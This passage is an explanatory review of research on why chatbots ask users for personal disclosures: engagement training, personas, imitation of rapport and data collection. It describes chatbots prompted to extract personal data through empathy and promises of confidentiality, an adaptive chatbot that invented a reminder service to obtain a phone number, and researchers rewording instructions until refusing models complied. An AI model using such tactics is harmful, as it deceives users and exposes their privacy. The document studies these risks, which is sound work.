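# Why chatbots ask users for personal disclosures and secrets

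## What counts as soliciting a disclosure, and the possible reasons for it

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model, which generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. People use them to write letters, fix code, look up symptoms, and sometimes just for company. During these conversations, some chatbots ask about the user's relationships, health, fears or secrets, often when the answer wouldn't affect the task. They may do this for several reasons, which can be impossible to tell apart from a single conversation.

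In a hypothetical case, a woman asks a chatbot to write an email to her manager requesting Friday off. The chatbot asks whether she wants paid or unpaid leave. She answers, and it writes the email. Then it asks whether things are all right at home and whether she is seeing anyone.

The question about paid leave is a *clarifying question* because the chatbot needs the answer to do what she asked. The question about home is an *intrusive question* because it concerns personal matters, she did not invite it, and it isn't necessary for the email. If she replies that she and her husband have just separated, that is *self-disclosure*, telling another party something personal about oneself. Getting her to do so is *elicitation*, which a chatbot can also do without asking a question. For example, remarking on how lonely Fridays can be might draw out the same disclosure, because people tend to answer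 one disclosure with one of their own. This habit is called *reciprocity*, and researchers have tested it with chatbots too.

Whether a question counts as soliciting a disclosure can depend on the task. If she had wanted a letter requesting leave to look after a sick relative, the chatbot could hardly have written it without asking about home. What the task needs is a less useful test when there is no task. On a *companion app*, which offers its chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant, the user may have come for this kind of talk, so the answer depends mostly on whether the user invited the subject.

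### Where a chatbot's questions come from

A developer first trains the model on an enormous body of text, much of it written by people to and about one another. During this stage, called pretraining, the model learns how conversations go, including the ones in which a friend notices a low mood and asks about it. The developer then trains the model on human preferences. People compare replies and mark the better one, and the developer uses their choices to build a *reward model*, a second model that scores replies. The developer adjusts the chatbot toward replies that score well. A company can also base the scores on what users do, such as whether they send another message, rather than on anyone's considered opinion.

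The operator, the company that offers the chatbot to the public, then writes a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The prompt may include a *persona*, a character for the model to play, with a name, a history and a manner. Many products also keep a memory of earlier chats and feed parts of it back to the model, so the chatbot may ask in April about a divorce the user mentioned in March.

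Any of these could produce the question about home. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists much the same stages as places where manipulative behaviour can enter a chatbot, either because it suits the business or as an accident of training. Its example of an accident is flattery. Reward models often give higher scores to replies that people perceive as helpful, and a compliment can seem helpful. A caring question could plausibly seem helpful in the same way, though flattery is better documented.

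### Four suspicions and an innocent explanation

One possible reason chatbots ask personal questions is that these questions keep people talking. *Engagement* is how long, how often and how intensively people use a product, and *retention* is the share of users who come back after a set time. If a company trains its chatbot to increase either measure, and personal questions happen to increase it, training will make those questions more common, even if nobody at the company intended this.

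The prying may also come from the operator's system prompt. A prompt that describes a jealous girlfriend will make a model act like one, for example by asking where the user was last night. The same model may never ask that under a different prompt.

Imitation alone can lead a chatbot to ask for personal disclosures, without any reward or instruction to do so. The model learned to talk from people, and people who are growing close ask each other personal questions, so it is likely to produce one when a conversation turns emotional.

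A chatbot may also ask because the company wants data. Answers about health or relationships can help the company personalize the product, target advertisements, or train later models, and they can also be sold. The principle of *data minimization* is meant to limit this by having companies collect only the personal data needed for a stated purpose. An operator can instruct a chatbot to seek personal facts, as Zhan and colleagues did in a randomized trial.

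A chatbot may ask for private information innocently, because it needs the answer to help the user. If someone asks whether a painkiller is safe to take, it would be careless not to ask about pregnancy, drinking and other medicines, even though those questions are as private as any a companion app asks.

If one of these explanations is right, it should leave traces that the others would not:

| Explanation | Expected if it is right | Would count against it |
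|---|---|---|
| Training for engagement | Questions rise when the developer rewards longer conversations or return visits | A model trained without that reward asks just as often |
| An assigned role | Questions change with the persona while the model stays the same | The questions survive when the operator removes the persona |
| Imitation of human rapport | Questions appear without instruction, mostly in emotional talk | They are as common in requests for spreadsheet formulas |
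| The company's wish for data | Questions aim at facts that the company stores, uses or sells | They wander over subjects of no use to the company |
| The answer is needed | A different answer changes what the chatbot does, and the questions stop once it has enough | The reply comes out the same whatever the user says |

Some of these reasons are easier to check than others. Anyone with access to a model can change its system prompt in an afternoon and see what changes in its behavior. Testing the effect of a reward requires access to the training, or a company willing to publish what it did. A company's wish for data is the hardest to confirm. A company that stores whole conversations will also store the answers to innocent questions, so a stored answer shows very little about why the chatbot asked. Questions that cluster on commercially valuable facts would be better evidence, and an internal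 document stating the aim would be better still.

The explanations can also all be true at once. An operator might write a flirtatious persona because flirtation brings people back. The model might then flirt in ways it learned from romance novels in its pretraining data, and the chatbot's memory feature might store users' answers for advertisers. If that chatbot asked about a user's last breakup, all four explanations would apply.

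Others have divided the subject similarly. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026) is a taxonomy from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group. A *dark pattern* is a design that misleads or pressures people into things they would not otherwise do. The taxonomy has separate headings for exploiting data and memory, for engagement that undermines users' autonomy, and for false social and emotional connection. 404 Media's news coverage, *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*, combines the three, saying that chatbots use people's desire for connection and that people keep paying, chatting and handing over data. On that reading, rapport is a means of getting engagement and data, so finding that a chatbot imitates human closeness would not show what the company's motive is.

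### "Unprompted Intimacy Probing"

Shi and colleagues identify Unprompted Intimacy Probing, in which the model "introduces emotionally personal or introspective topics without user prompting", as a dark pattern that works through conversation instead of buttons and menus. They started with patterns from earlier research, then went through 482 incidents labelled "LLM" or "chatbot" in two public databases of AI failures. They added new categories, including this one, when several incidents from different sources had the same structure and no existing category fitted. Their cited example is a 2024 post on a Reddit forum for users of Character.AI, a platform where people create chatbot characters and talk to them. The post is about bots that ask "can I ask you a question" and then move on to names, relationships or mental health.

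The 482 incidents range from fake therapists to slanted election answers, so the figure doesn't measure how often chatbots pry. The definition also mentions possible causes. It says the pattern can draw out disclosures that "may deepen engagement or aid data profiling", which are two of the four suspicions, offered as possibilities. Shi and colleagues say they judge a pattern by its effect on users and deliberately leave intent aside, since outsiders often can't tell whether a company designed a behaviour or merely ended up with it. That is a sensible way to build a category, but placing a question in it doesn't show why the chatbot asked it.

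They then showed the patterns to 34 people in video interviews of 60 to 90 minutes. Each participant read eleven scenarios, one per pattern, each with a manipulative and a neutral reply. In the scenario on probing, a user's idle chat with an AI character has become dull. The neutral chatbot offers to keep things low-key. The manipulative one asks permission for something "kind of personal", and when the user balks, it apologizes and says it likes getting to know people deeply because the chats then feel more real.

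Participants recognized some manipulative patterns far more often than others. Thirty-one of the 34 recognized manipulation when a chatbot turned sexual with a 14-year-old, and as many did when one slipped in product recommendations, but only 15 saw a problem with undisclosed training sources. The exact rates deserve some caution because the paper's overall totals are inconsistent. It reports recognition in 310 of 374 comparisons, or about nine patterns per person, but also gives an average of roughly 7.5.

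The interviews are more useful than the counts for understanding intrusive questions. Many participants found the probing unsettling, and one felt the chatbot was "snooping" on their privacy. But participants who felt uncomfortable did not always consider the chatbot manipulative. P16 said the question crossed a line but would not call it manipulative. Elsewhere, the paper reports that P16 enjoyed it as a fun twist, because someone who talks to a chatbot for fun wants to have fun. Another participant recalled a real chat about careers in which a model asked a personal question about their boss, which they found intrusive. A human careers adviser might well have asked the same question because they needed the answer to give advice.

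All the participants were between 18 and 29, and many studied computer science or a related field. The researchers wrote only one scenario for each pattern, so participants might have reacted quite differently to another question in another setting. Participants were also reading somebody else's conversation, so the study could not measure whether they would have answered the question themselves if it came from a character they had known for months.

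### What people tell chatbots unasked

Elicitation is hard to identify in chat logs because people volunteer so much personal information. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) studied WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, older OpenAI models. The users had agreed to share their chats in return for free access. A commercial detector flagged identifying information in more than 70% of the queries examined, and almost 15% touched on a sensitive topic beyond identifying information, such as sexual preferences or drug use. Users probably have similar habits with newer models.

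Users disclosed much of this information in the request itself. One revealed their drug use by asking how much cannabis to put in a single glass of milk for microdosing. Others pasted in work messages or details about a student who needed a recommendation letter. Identifying details appeared in 48% of translation requests.

The 70% figure overstates self-disclosure, though. The detector flags any name or organization, whether or not it relates to the user, and it found people's names in 89% of story-writing conversations. Many of those people were presumably fictional. WildChat's curators had also removed some identifiers beforehand, which lowers the figure, while free access through a research site may have attracted people with more sensitive or forbidden requests, which would raise it.

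In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. Of these, 237 also donated their chats, which came to 4,664 sessions and nearly 465,000 messages. Emotional and social support came up in 80.3% of the sessions, and romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0%. Among high-disclosure conversations, 60.8% featured emotional distress, 18.0% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use.

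Fiction complicates this evidence too. The supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, gives sample summaries for each topic. One under emotional support describes the user asking a wise and experienced being for the strength to carry on a legacy during an ongoing conflict, which sounds much more like a fantasy hero's problem than the user's own. The donors were also not typical, since they reported more self-disclosure than the people who didn't share their chats. They also chose which conversations to share.

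Zhang and colleagues also found that users who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots reported lower well-being than other users, and that the gap was wider among those more willing to disclose. The standardized coefficient for that interaction was −0.38 (95% confidence interval −0.63 to −0.14), where zero would mean that disclosure made no difference to the gap. The result is fairly fragile, because when the researchers instead classified users by how they described their relationship with the chatbot, the coefficient shrank to −0.11 and the interval included zero. A single survey also can't establish whether confiding in a chatbot makes people unhappier or whether unhappy people seek out a companion and tell it more.

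People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were also more willing to disclose to chatbots. Lonely users may need little prompting, so their logs could contain many secrets even if the chatbot never asked for any. A disclosure in a log therefore doesn't prove that the chatbot solicited it. A researcher has to check whether the chatbot asked for it in the preceding message and whether it had any use for the answer. Even if the chatbot did ask, the user might have disclosed the information anyway, so the most convincing evidence comes from a comparison group of similar people talking to a chatbot that does not ask.

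## A randomized trial of chatbots told to collect personal information

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether a scammer could use a custom chatbot to get personal information out of people. Anyone can put such a chatbot on a public platform by writing a system prompt. The researchers built twelve chatbots, told nine to collect personal information, and kept the other three for comparison. They then randomly assigned 502 people to talk to one chatbot each. The trial also helps explain why chatbots ask for personal information, because the researchers knew exactly what they had told each one to do.

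The twelve chatbots combined three models with four system prompts. Two models were versions of Meta's Llama 3, one with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and one with 70 billion. The third was a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. All three date from 2023 or 2024 and are old now. The researchers chose models they could run on their university's computers, which kept participants' disclosures away from outside companies.

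The four prompts were:

- **Benign:** the default prompt, which tells the model to act as a conversational AI and chat with users.
- **Direct:** ask openly for personal information in every exchange.
- **User-benefit:** first do what the user wants, then ask for personal information.
- **Reciprocal:** do both of those things, but also respond with empathy, tell short stories about other people's experiences, validate the user's feelings, avoid judgment and promise confidentiality.

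All three models declined when the researchers plainly told them to ask users for personal information. The researchers then reworded the instruction until the models complied, even though Meta and Mistral had presumably trained them to be wary of such requests.

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and paid them $4 for about 20 minutes. They told participants only that the study was about the experience of using a chatbot. Participants could talk about whatever they liked and were given some sample openings. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire, learned the study's real purpose, and could withdraw their data.

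Of the 600 people who finished the trial, the researchers excluded 60 for failing attention checks, 30 for hardly interacting with the chatbot, and 8 for giving the same answer throughout the questionnaire. Excluding people after random assignment can bias a comparison, for instance if people talked less to the chatbots that asked for the most personal information. That probably didn't matter much here, since each of the twelve groups ended up with 40 to 45 people.

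### The same model with and without the instruction

The researchers read the conversations and coded how often each chatbot asked for personal data. In 84.9% of conversations under the benign prompt, the chatbot rarely asked. That was true of only 2.5% to 7.4% of conversations under the other three prompts, and how often the chatbot asked did not differ significantly among those three.

Each model had the same training whichever prompt it received, so neither a reward for engagement nor imitation of human conversation can explain the difference. A system prompt is therefore enough to make a chatbot that seldom asks about people's lives ask constantly.

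A commercial chatbot might ask for personal information because of its training rather than an instruction in its system prompt. The only way to check for an instruction is to read the prompt, which outsiders have managed for a few products. Even finding one would not show why the company wrote it. Zhan and colleagues wrote their instruction to collect data, but a company might write a similar one to make its chatbot seem friendlier, and users would see much the same questions.

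The benign chatbots had also learned to talk from people, yet they seldom asked personal questions. This is some evidence that imitation alone doesn't produce much prying in a short, ordinary chat. It might produce more in an emotional conversation or after weeks of talking to the same user, but the trial tested neither. Each participant had a single session with a chatbot that was new to them.

Other evidence also suggests that models seldom ask questions by default, and so seldom ask personal ones. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) uses logs of real conversations to examine how people and models establish that they understand each other. People were three times as likely as models to clarify something, and sixteen times as likely to make a follow-up request. These figures cover questions and requests of every kind, and users have more reason to follow up because they are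 the ones who want something done.

The models kept some of their usual behavior despite the prompts. The direct prompt did not tell the chatbot to help the user before asking for data, but 54.1% of the direct chatbots did so anyway. This made them behave much like the user-benefit chatbots, which may explain why the two prompts had such similar results.

### How much people disclosed

Zhan and colleagues counted disclosures with NuExtract, a language model specialized in extracting facts from text. They gave it 103 categories of personal information, ranging from names and hobbies to credit card numbers, and added up the items it found in each conversation. One of the researchers also coded 60 conversations by hand. Agreement with NuExtract was 0.818 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Microsoft's Presidio, an older detection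 tool, scored 0.32.

The count treats all facts alike, so a hobby adds as much as an illness. It also includes lies, since NuExtract could not check whether participants were telling the truth. People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. They disclosed health conditions and income less often, perhaps because they were more careful with these or because the chatbots asked about them less.

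The researchers used the Kruskal-Wallis test because the counts were far from a bell curve and a few very talkative participants can distort an average. The test ranks everyone by how many items they disclosed, then checks whether the groups' ranks differ by more than chance would explain. The researchers then used Dunn's test to compare the groups two at a time, and corrected for the number of comparisons.

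People disclosed the least to the benign chatbots, where most counts were close to zero. They disclosed significantly more to the reciprocal chatbots, and significantly more again to the direct and user-benefit ones, which did not differ significantly from each other. Each significant difference had a p-value below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand trials. The Kruskal-Wallis statistic was 218.96. Dividing it by one less than the number of participants gives the share of the variation in ranks associated with the prompt, about 44%, which is a lot for a few paragraphs of text that participants never saw.

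King's College London's press release for the study, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), says malicious chatbots can get users to reveal "up to 12.5 times more" personal information. The press release doesn't explain where that figure came from. It isn't in the paper, Zhan and colleagues' conference slides, or *Malicious LLMs deceive people*, a summary from the researchers' own HASP Lab. Somebody may have calculated it from the raw counts by dividing the average for the most successful chatbot by the average for a benign one.

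Even if the arithmetic is right, small changes in the benign counts would change the ratio a lot because those counts are so close to zero. If people disclosed five items to one chatbot and 0.4 to another, the ratio would be 12.5, but lowering the second figure to 0.2 would double it to 25.

The counts for the benign chatbots may also be unusually low. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that people volunteer plenty of personal information to ordinary chatbots when they want help with tasks such as writing a letter or translating a message. Paid study participants often have no such task, so they have less reason to mention their own lives. The gap in disclosure between ordinary chatbots and those told to collect personal information could therefore be smaller in everyday use than it was in the trial.

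### Which prompt worked best

Zhan and colleagues call the reciprocal strategy the most effective, both in the paper's summary and in their slides. This seems to contradict their counts, which show that people disclosed more to the direct and user-benefit chatbots. They explain the difference when discussing the study's limitations, where they write that the reciprocal chatbots drew "less but more truthful data". By "most effective", they mean that the reciprocal prompt got people to disclose a lot without making them wary.

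| Prompt | Amount disclosed | Perceived privacy risk | Share of the 40 confirmed fakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Least | Low | 7.5% |
| Direct | Most, level with user-benefit | High | 40% |
| User-benefit | Most, level with direct | High | 42.5% |
| Reciprocal | In between | Low | 10% |

Participants felt that the direct and user-benefit chatbots asked for too much, and that their questions were less relevant and less justified. They also rated these chatbots as riskier for their privacy. The reciprocal chatbots asked for personal information roughly as often, but participants viewed them much more favorably. Their ratings did not differ significantly from those of the benign chatbots on trust, or on whether the questions were relevant and justified. This does not show that the ratings were the same, because the researchers had recruited only enough people to detect medium-sized differences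 and could easily have missed small ones.

After the conversation, the researchers asked participants whether they had given the chatbot fake information. To check their answers, the researchers took 70 people who admitted doing so and 70 who said they had been truthful, and compared what they had told the chatbot with the details Prolific held about them. They could do this only when someone had mentioned something Prolific also recorded, such as their age or job status. Of the 41 people they could check who admitted giving fake information, 40 had lied. Of the 20 they could check who said they had been truthful, 17 had given matching details.

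Of the 40 people confirmed to have given false information, 33 had talked to a direct or user-benefit chatbot, four to a reciprocal one and three to a benign one. The benign chatbots rarely asked for anything, so people had few occasions to lie. The reciprocal chatbots asked as often as the direct and user-benefit ones, which makes their low count more informative. The numbers are small, and a check on age and job status can't establish whether people told the truth about their illnesses or marriages.

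The researchers did not subtract the false answers from the counts, so the trial doesn't show which prompt collected the most true facts. It might still have been the direct prompt. A scammer would probably prefer the reciprocal prompt anyway, because a short list of mostly true facts is easier to use than a longer one with an unknown number of lies, and a victim who feels comfortable is less likely to leave.

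People disclosed more to the empathetic chatbot than to one with no instruction to ask for personal information, but less than they did to one that asked bluntly. Euronews (2025) left out this distinction when it reported that people were more likely to share personal information with chatbots that first used empathy or emotional support to gain their trust.

The participants' comments help explain why the reciprocal chatbots felt safer. One said the chatbot's way of making conversation made them comfortable enough to share more of their concerns. Another noticed that it was asking for personal information but didn't really mind, because it asked politely and kindly and the questions weren't too sensitive. The prompt combined empathy with stories and a promise of confidentiality, so the trial can't isolate the effect of empathy. A minority of participants found the stories artificial, but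 nobody complained about the supportive tone.

### The larger model got more out of people

People disclosed significantly more to the 70-billion-parameter Llama than to either of the smaller models, but they did not rate the privacy risk any higher. The most useful comparison is between the two Llamas, because they differ mainly in size. The Mistral model tended to stop asking for data after the first few exchanges, despite its instructions, which put it at a disadvantage apart from its size.

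In the conversations, the larger model seemed better at connecting personal questions to what the user had just said. One participant told the smaller Llama that they lived near the coast and that every beach is unique. It replied that it was glad they enjoyed exploring beaches, then asked what they did for a living. Another participant, who may well have been joking, told the larger Llama that they liked to dance with the squirrels. It gave some facts about squirrel species, then asked whether they had a family or roommates to share their "dancing and squirrel-filled life" with.

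Current models are far better at conversation than any of these three. If the pattern holds, they could make intrusive questions harder to notice, provided they follow instructions to ask them. Zhan and colleagues also tried their prompts on GPT-4o, a leading commercial model at the time, and it responded much as the open models had. That test used made-up user messages, so it shows that GPT-4o would ask for personal information, but not how people would have answered.

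### Comparison with a web form

Companies can already collect personal information with a form, so Zhan and colleagues tested one. They recruited another 50 people and invited them to provide information about themselves before chatting, in return for a more personalized experience. The form had 14 fields, including age, income, religion and number of children, plus an open question about anything else that might help. No personalization or chat followed, and the researchers explained this at the end.

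Only 12 of the 50 (24%) disclosed anything. Three filled in every field, and all three gave false information. Among people who talked to the 70-billion-parameter Llama, 39 of 40 (97.5%) disclosed something under the user-benefit prompt and 40 of 43 (93%) did under the reciprocal prompt.

The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the comparison favors the chatbots. The researchers ran the form separately from the main trial, so they didn't randomly assign people to a form or a chatbot. They also chose the two most successful chatbots for the comparison. The form told people that answering was optional and gave them a button to skip the question. A chatbot's question has no such button, and ignoring it can feel rude.

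They also report that people answered 84% and 88% of the two chatbots' questions, while only 6% of people completed the whole form. The chatbot figures are the average share of questions that people answered, whereas the form figure is the share of people who answered everything. Someone who filled in 13 of the 14 fields would not count toward the 6%, but answering the same share of a chatbot's questions would be above average for either chatbot.

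The difference in what people wrote is easier to interpret. The form's open question got three replies, all about as revealing as "I like country music". In each chatbot group, more than 90% of people went beyond the form's fixed fields, mentioning things like relatives, health problems or who they lived with. One participant asked a reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice. The chatbot asked whether they were planning a wedding soon and how the couple had met, though only the first answer could affect the advice. The participant replied that they had met at 16 and that their mother had opposed the relationship and still did. A form would have been very unlikely to collect this, because its designer would not have known to ask about it.

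To collect much personal information, a chatbot had to ask for it as well as replace the form with a conversation, since the benign chatbots also talked with users and collected very little.

### A chatbot that adapts to each user

The prompts in that trial did not adapt to the user. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Power of Words*, tested a chatbot that changed its approach to suit each person. (This is not the Zhang team that surveyed Character.AI users.) In November 2024, they studied 84 adults, mostly university students, recruited through WeChat groups in China. Each person had nine conversations, covering study, work and everyday life.

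Half the versions of the chatbot sought a particular kind of information, such as finances or health, and the rest sought any personal information. The chatbot had four tactics: moving from small talk to personal matters, saying something wrong about the user so that they would correct it, mentioning what other people do, and giving a misleading reason for asking. Some versions used only one tactic, and another picked one at random each time. The adaptive version used a language model to estimate how willing the user seemed to disclose information and how precise their answers were, then chose a tactic to match. It also checked whether its next message would seem intrusive and, if so, rewrote it.

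When trying to get a particular kind of information, the adaptive version succeeded in 73.3% of conversations, compared with 56.8% for random tactics and 46.2% to 63.3% for single tactics. The comparison version had the same goal and rewriting step but none of the tactics. Its success rate is unclear because the paper gives both 20.2% and 32.7% without reconciling them. The paper uses the lower figure for its headline claim that the tactics increased success by 205.4%, or roughly tripled it. Even the adaptive version's success rate is only slightly more than double the higher figure.

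Both estimates are based on very few people. The chatbot had seven versions, each with and without a particular target, so an even split would put six people in each group. With nine conversations each, one or two unusually open participants could change a group's success rate substantially. The coders also counted disclosures without checking whether they were true, although participants said afterwards that they had used real information.

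Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the three models they tested, GPT-4o and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen. But GPT-4o wrote every message that users saw, and the other models only did the planning, so the result provides little evidence about whether a small model could have conducted the conversation itself.

Every version was told to collect personal information, including the comparison version, which got some in 54.8% of its conversations when it had a particular target. Unlike Zhan and colleagues' trial, the study therefore can't show what effect that instruction has. It does suggest that how a chatbot asks makes a considerable difference once it has the instruction.

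The researchers also conclude that users failed to detect the manipulation. They base this largely on ratings, where the adaptive chatbot scored about the same as the comparison version when it had a target and higher when it didn't. The groups were so small that the study could only have detected a large drop in ratings. Participants complained that several of the other versions went off topic, so some noticed that the conversation was taking an odd direction, even if they didn't suspect why.

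Many participants took the chatbot's intrusive questions as attempts to help them. P71, for example, assumed it was asking for more information to solve the task better. Others responded to its manner, describing it as polite, patient or warm, and P50 found it hard to refuse because it seemed so enthusiastic.

The chatbot could encourage this mistake by inventing a use for the answer. One participant wanted help managing their time before final exams and mentioned being distracted by an online game. The chatbot offered to set up personalized reminders and said it would need their phone number. The participant gave it, and the chatbot said the reminders were ready, but there was no reminder service. The request would have been reasonable if the service had existed, and the participant could not have known from the conversation that it didn't.

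In another conversation, the chatbot offered to sync a user's files if they gave it their login for a work system. The user refused because company policy prohibited sharing the password, but they apparently didn't doubt that the chatbot could sync the files.

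## Experiments on rapport: reciprocity, familiarity and warmth

Zhan and colleagues told their chatbots to collect personal information, and *Power of Words* did the same. If chatbots pry because they imitate people, they should do it without being told to. Most experiments on rapport test how people respond when a machine pries, and far fewer test whether a model starts doing so on its own.

Psychologists often use *social penetration theory* to describe how people get close. Two people who have just met stick to safe subjects such as work and films, then move on to more intimate ones as they come to trust each other. Each step carries a small risk, because the other person might judge them or repeat what they said. Reciprocity tends to keep the two at about the same level of intimacy, according to *Personally speaking*, a 2026 paper on disclosure to conversational assistants. It isn't clear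 why people reciprocate. Ravichander and Black (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Self-Disclosure in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, list several possible reasons, including that people may feel they owe something in return or may take a disclosure as a sign of trust and liking.

### A computer that talked about itself

A machine doesn't have to be intelligent to get people to disclose personal information. *Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) showed this more than twenty years before ChatGPT, using a computer that interviewed people about themselves. One of the questions, quoted in *Mobile Health Interventions*, was what they had done in their lives that they felt most guilty about.

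Some people got only the questions, while others first read a statement about the computer. *Disclosure decisions* (Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example in which the computer said it could run at up to 266 megahertz, but rarely got used to its full potential because most people's programs didn't need that speed. It then asked, "What has been your biggest disappointment in life?"

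In Moon's first experiment, people disclosed more when the computer shared information about itself before asking questions. The order of the questions also mattered, and Moon argued for starting with easy ones to warm people up. In a second experiment, intimate exchanges affected how people behaved as consumers in later interactions.

The computer had no feelings about its processor, so a user who confides in a chatbot after it mentions a bad day needn't believe that it really had a bad day. The computer's remark about unused potential may also have worked partly as a hint about what sort of disappointment to mention.

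But the experiment provides little evidence about why a modern chatbot asks personal questions. Moon chose the computer's statements to test whether they would get people to disclose more, and discussed what the results meant for marketing research. A company that wanted data could use the same method.

The effect may also have weakened since 2000. Moon's work is part of Computers Are Social Actors (CASA) research, which found that people apply social habits such as politeness to machines. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* points out that participants in the original studies in the early 1990s mostly used computers for email and word processing, so a computer that behaved socially was new to them.

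Themistocleous and colleagues tested statements similar to Moon's in an online form. They put 18 questions to 1,276 people in the UK on behalf of a fictional company. Some questions were about drug use and sex, and people could decline to answer any of them. One version of the form mentioned, for instance, that the company operated in 17 countries before asking how often people travelled abroad. Such statements did not help, as people answered 90.9% of the questions with them and 92.0% without. Explaining what the answer was for raised the figure slightly, to 93.3%.

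Question order made a clearer difference. People answered 93.9% of the questions when the form began with the mildest ones, compared with 89.8% when it began with the most invasive. All these differences are small, partly because people were already answering about nine questions in ten. The p-values for the statements also look wrong. A gap of 1.3 percentage points had a p-value of 0.05, while a gap of 1.1 points had one of 0.997, even though the groups were about the same size.

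Ravichander and Black tested reciprocity in real conversations rather than on a form, using a chatbot on Amazon's Alexa speakers. They randomly assigned 1,507 users to one of two versions. One talked about its day and told a personal anecdote from the start, while the other disclosed things only later, about subjects like films and television.

In the 319 conversations that users rated, users disclosed something in 24.3% of turns after the chatbot had done so, compared with 10.5% of other turns. These figures compare different moments in the conversations rather than the two randomly assigned groups, and people may talk about themselves more when discussing their day than when playing a word game. Comparing the groups is fairer but less direct. Users of the version that disclosed early used nearly 50% more first-person pronouns, but their replies weren't significantly longer. Most disclosures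 were probably mild, since even naming a favourite film counted.

A chatbot can also disclose too much. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) gave 193 university students a short, scripted session with an AI counselor. The counselor disclosed either nothing about itself, a little, or supposedly deep emotions. When it looked like a machine, students felt closest to it if it disclosed a little. When it looked human, their ratings generally rose with the depth of disclosure. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier studies that a chatbot's disclosures help only if they seem relevant and appropriate.

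This could help distinguish imitation from training for engagement. A model trained on users' reactions would be more likely to stop at the depth users like than one that merely copied people, because going further might drive users away.

### A companion or a stranger

People sometimes confide in strangers, especially ones they don't expect to see again, such as someone next to them on a train. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) tested whether the same effect occurs with a chatbot.

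In one experiment, 127 Americans chatted with a chatbot twice, about a day apart, for roughly three or four minutes each time. For 64 of them, the chatbot introduced itself as a friendly companion that would remember them and get to know them better, and it displayed the first chat above the second. For the other 63, it called itself a friendly stranger and said it wouldn't remember anything.

Both chatbots asked the same scripted questions, and GPT-4o wrote only the short acknowledgments of people's answers. One chat was about tastes in areas such as books, music and cooking, and the other was about loneliness and included a question about whether any losses or broken relationships still caused pain. Half the participants had the loneliness chat on the first day, and half on the second.

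| Average for the chat about loneliness | First day: stranger | First day: companion | Second day: stranger | Second day: companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort disclosing (1–7) | 5.92 | 5.20 | 6.04 | 5.87 |
| Enjoyment (1–7) | 5.09 | 4.88 | 4.77 | 5.70 |
| Desire to continue (1–7) | 4.73 | 4.66 | 4.27 | 5.24 |
| Words written | 83.0 | 66.0 | 89.9 | 79.9 |

On the first day, people were significantly more comfortable discussing loneliness with the stranger than with the companion. When people discussed it on the second day, after a chat about books and music, the difference was no longer significant. People who had the chats in this order enjoyed discussing loneliness more with the companion, and were keener to continue using it. Cox and colleagues compared the chatbots on six measures and in several combinations of day and topic. With that many comparisons, and p-values between 0.016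 and 0.036, one or two of the significant differences could easily be due to chance.

The study can't show which chatbot got people to disclose more, because the researchers deliberately didn't read what people wrote. They counted words instead, but a longer answer isn't necessarily more intimate. In the chats about loneliness, people wrote an average of 86.3 words to the stranger chatbot and 73.1 to the companion, but the difference wasn't significant. People rated themselves about equally honest with both chatbots.

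Participants' comments suggest why the stranger felt safer at first. One wrote, "It wouldn't remember anything so I YOLO'd and shared personal info". Someone who talked to the companion thought it was "getting friendly but it's just harvesting some info". Another said that starting with easy topics may have made them more open with the companion about their relationships.

The researchers actually logged everything people wrote to both chatbots, to fix technical problems and count words. A chatbot's promise to forget can therefore make people more comfortable even if the operator keeps the conversation. Zhan and colleagues' reciprocal prompt also promised confidentiality, which may have contributed to its effect.

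A companion chatbot that asks about heartbreak in its first conversation imitates human friendship poorly. A better imitation would start with an easy topic such as music and leave more personal questions for later. But a company might also want this pattern for commercial reasons, since people who began with easy topics were keener to continue with the companion than with the stranger. A model trained to keep conversations going could learn the same pattern. Gradually more personal questions could therefore come from imitating friendship or from trying to keep users talking. Participants only said that they wanted to continue, and the study did not test whether they would have come back by choice.

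### How training could produce personal questions

A model could plausibly learn to ask personal questions from the conversations in its pretraining data. When a user mentions a breakup, it might then ask what happened, even if the user only wanted help finding a flat.

Human preferences could then strengthen the habit. *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask*, a study of conversations between people, found that asking questions encourages disclosure and makes the asker more likable. If the people who compare a chatbot's replies also find askers more likable, the reward model will come to favor replies that ask about the user. However, someone comparing replies to another person's request may care less about such questions than someone in the conversation.

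Developers also train models to have particular personalities, which some call *character training*. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) notes that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic builds models that maintain a "warm relationship" with users. A model trained to be curious might become curious about users' lives as well as their work.

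Ibrahim and colleagues tested what else changes when a developer makes a model warmer. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on the new replies.

To check that the training had worked, the researchers used GPT-2, an older language model, to estimate how much more likely a piece of text is to follow "The friend said" than "The stranger said". All five models scored higher on this measure after training, so they had come to sound more like a friend.

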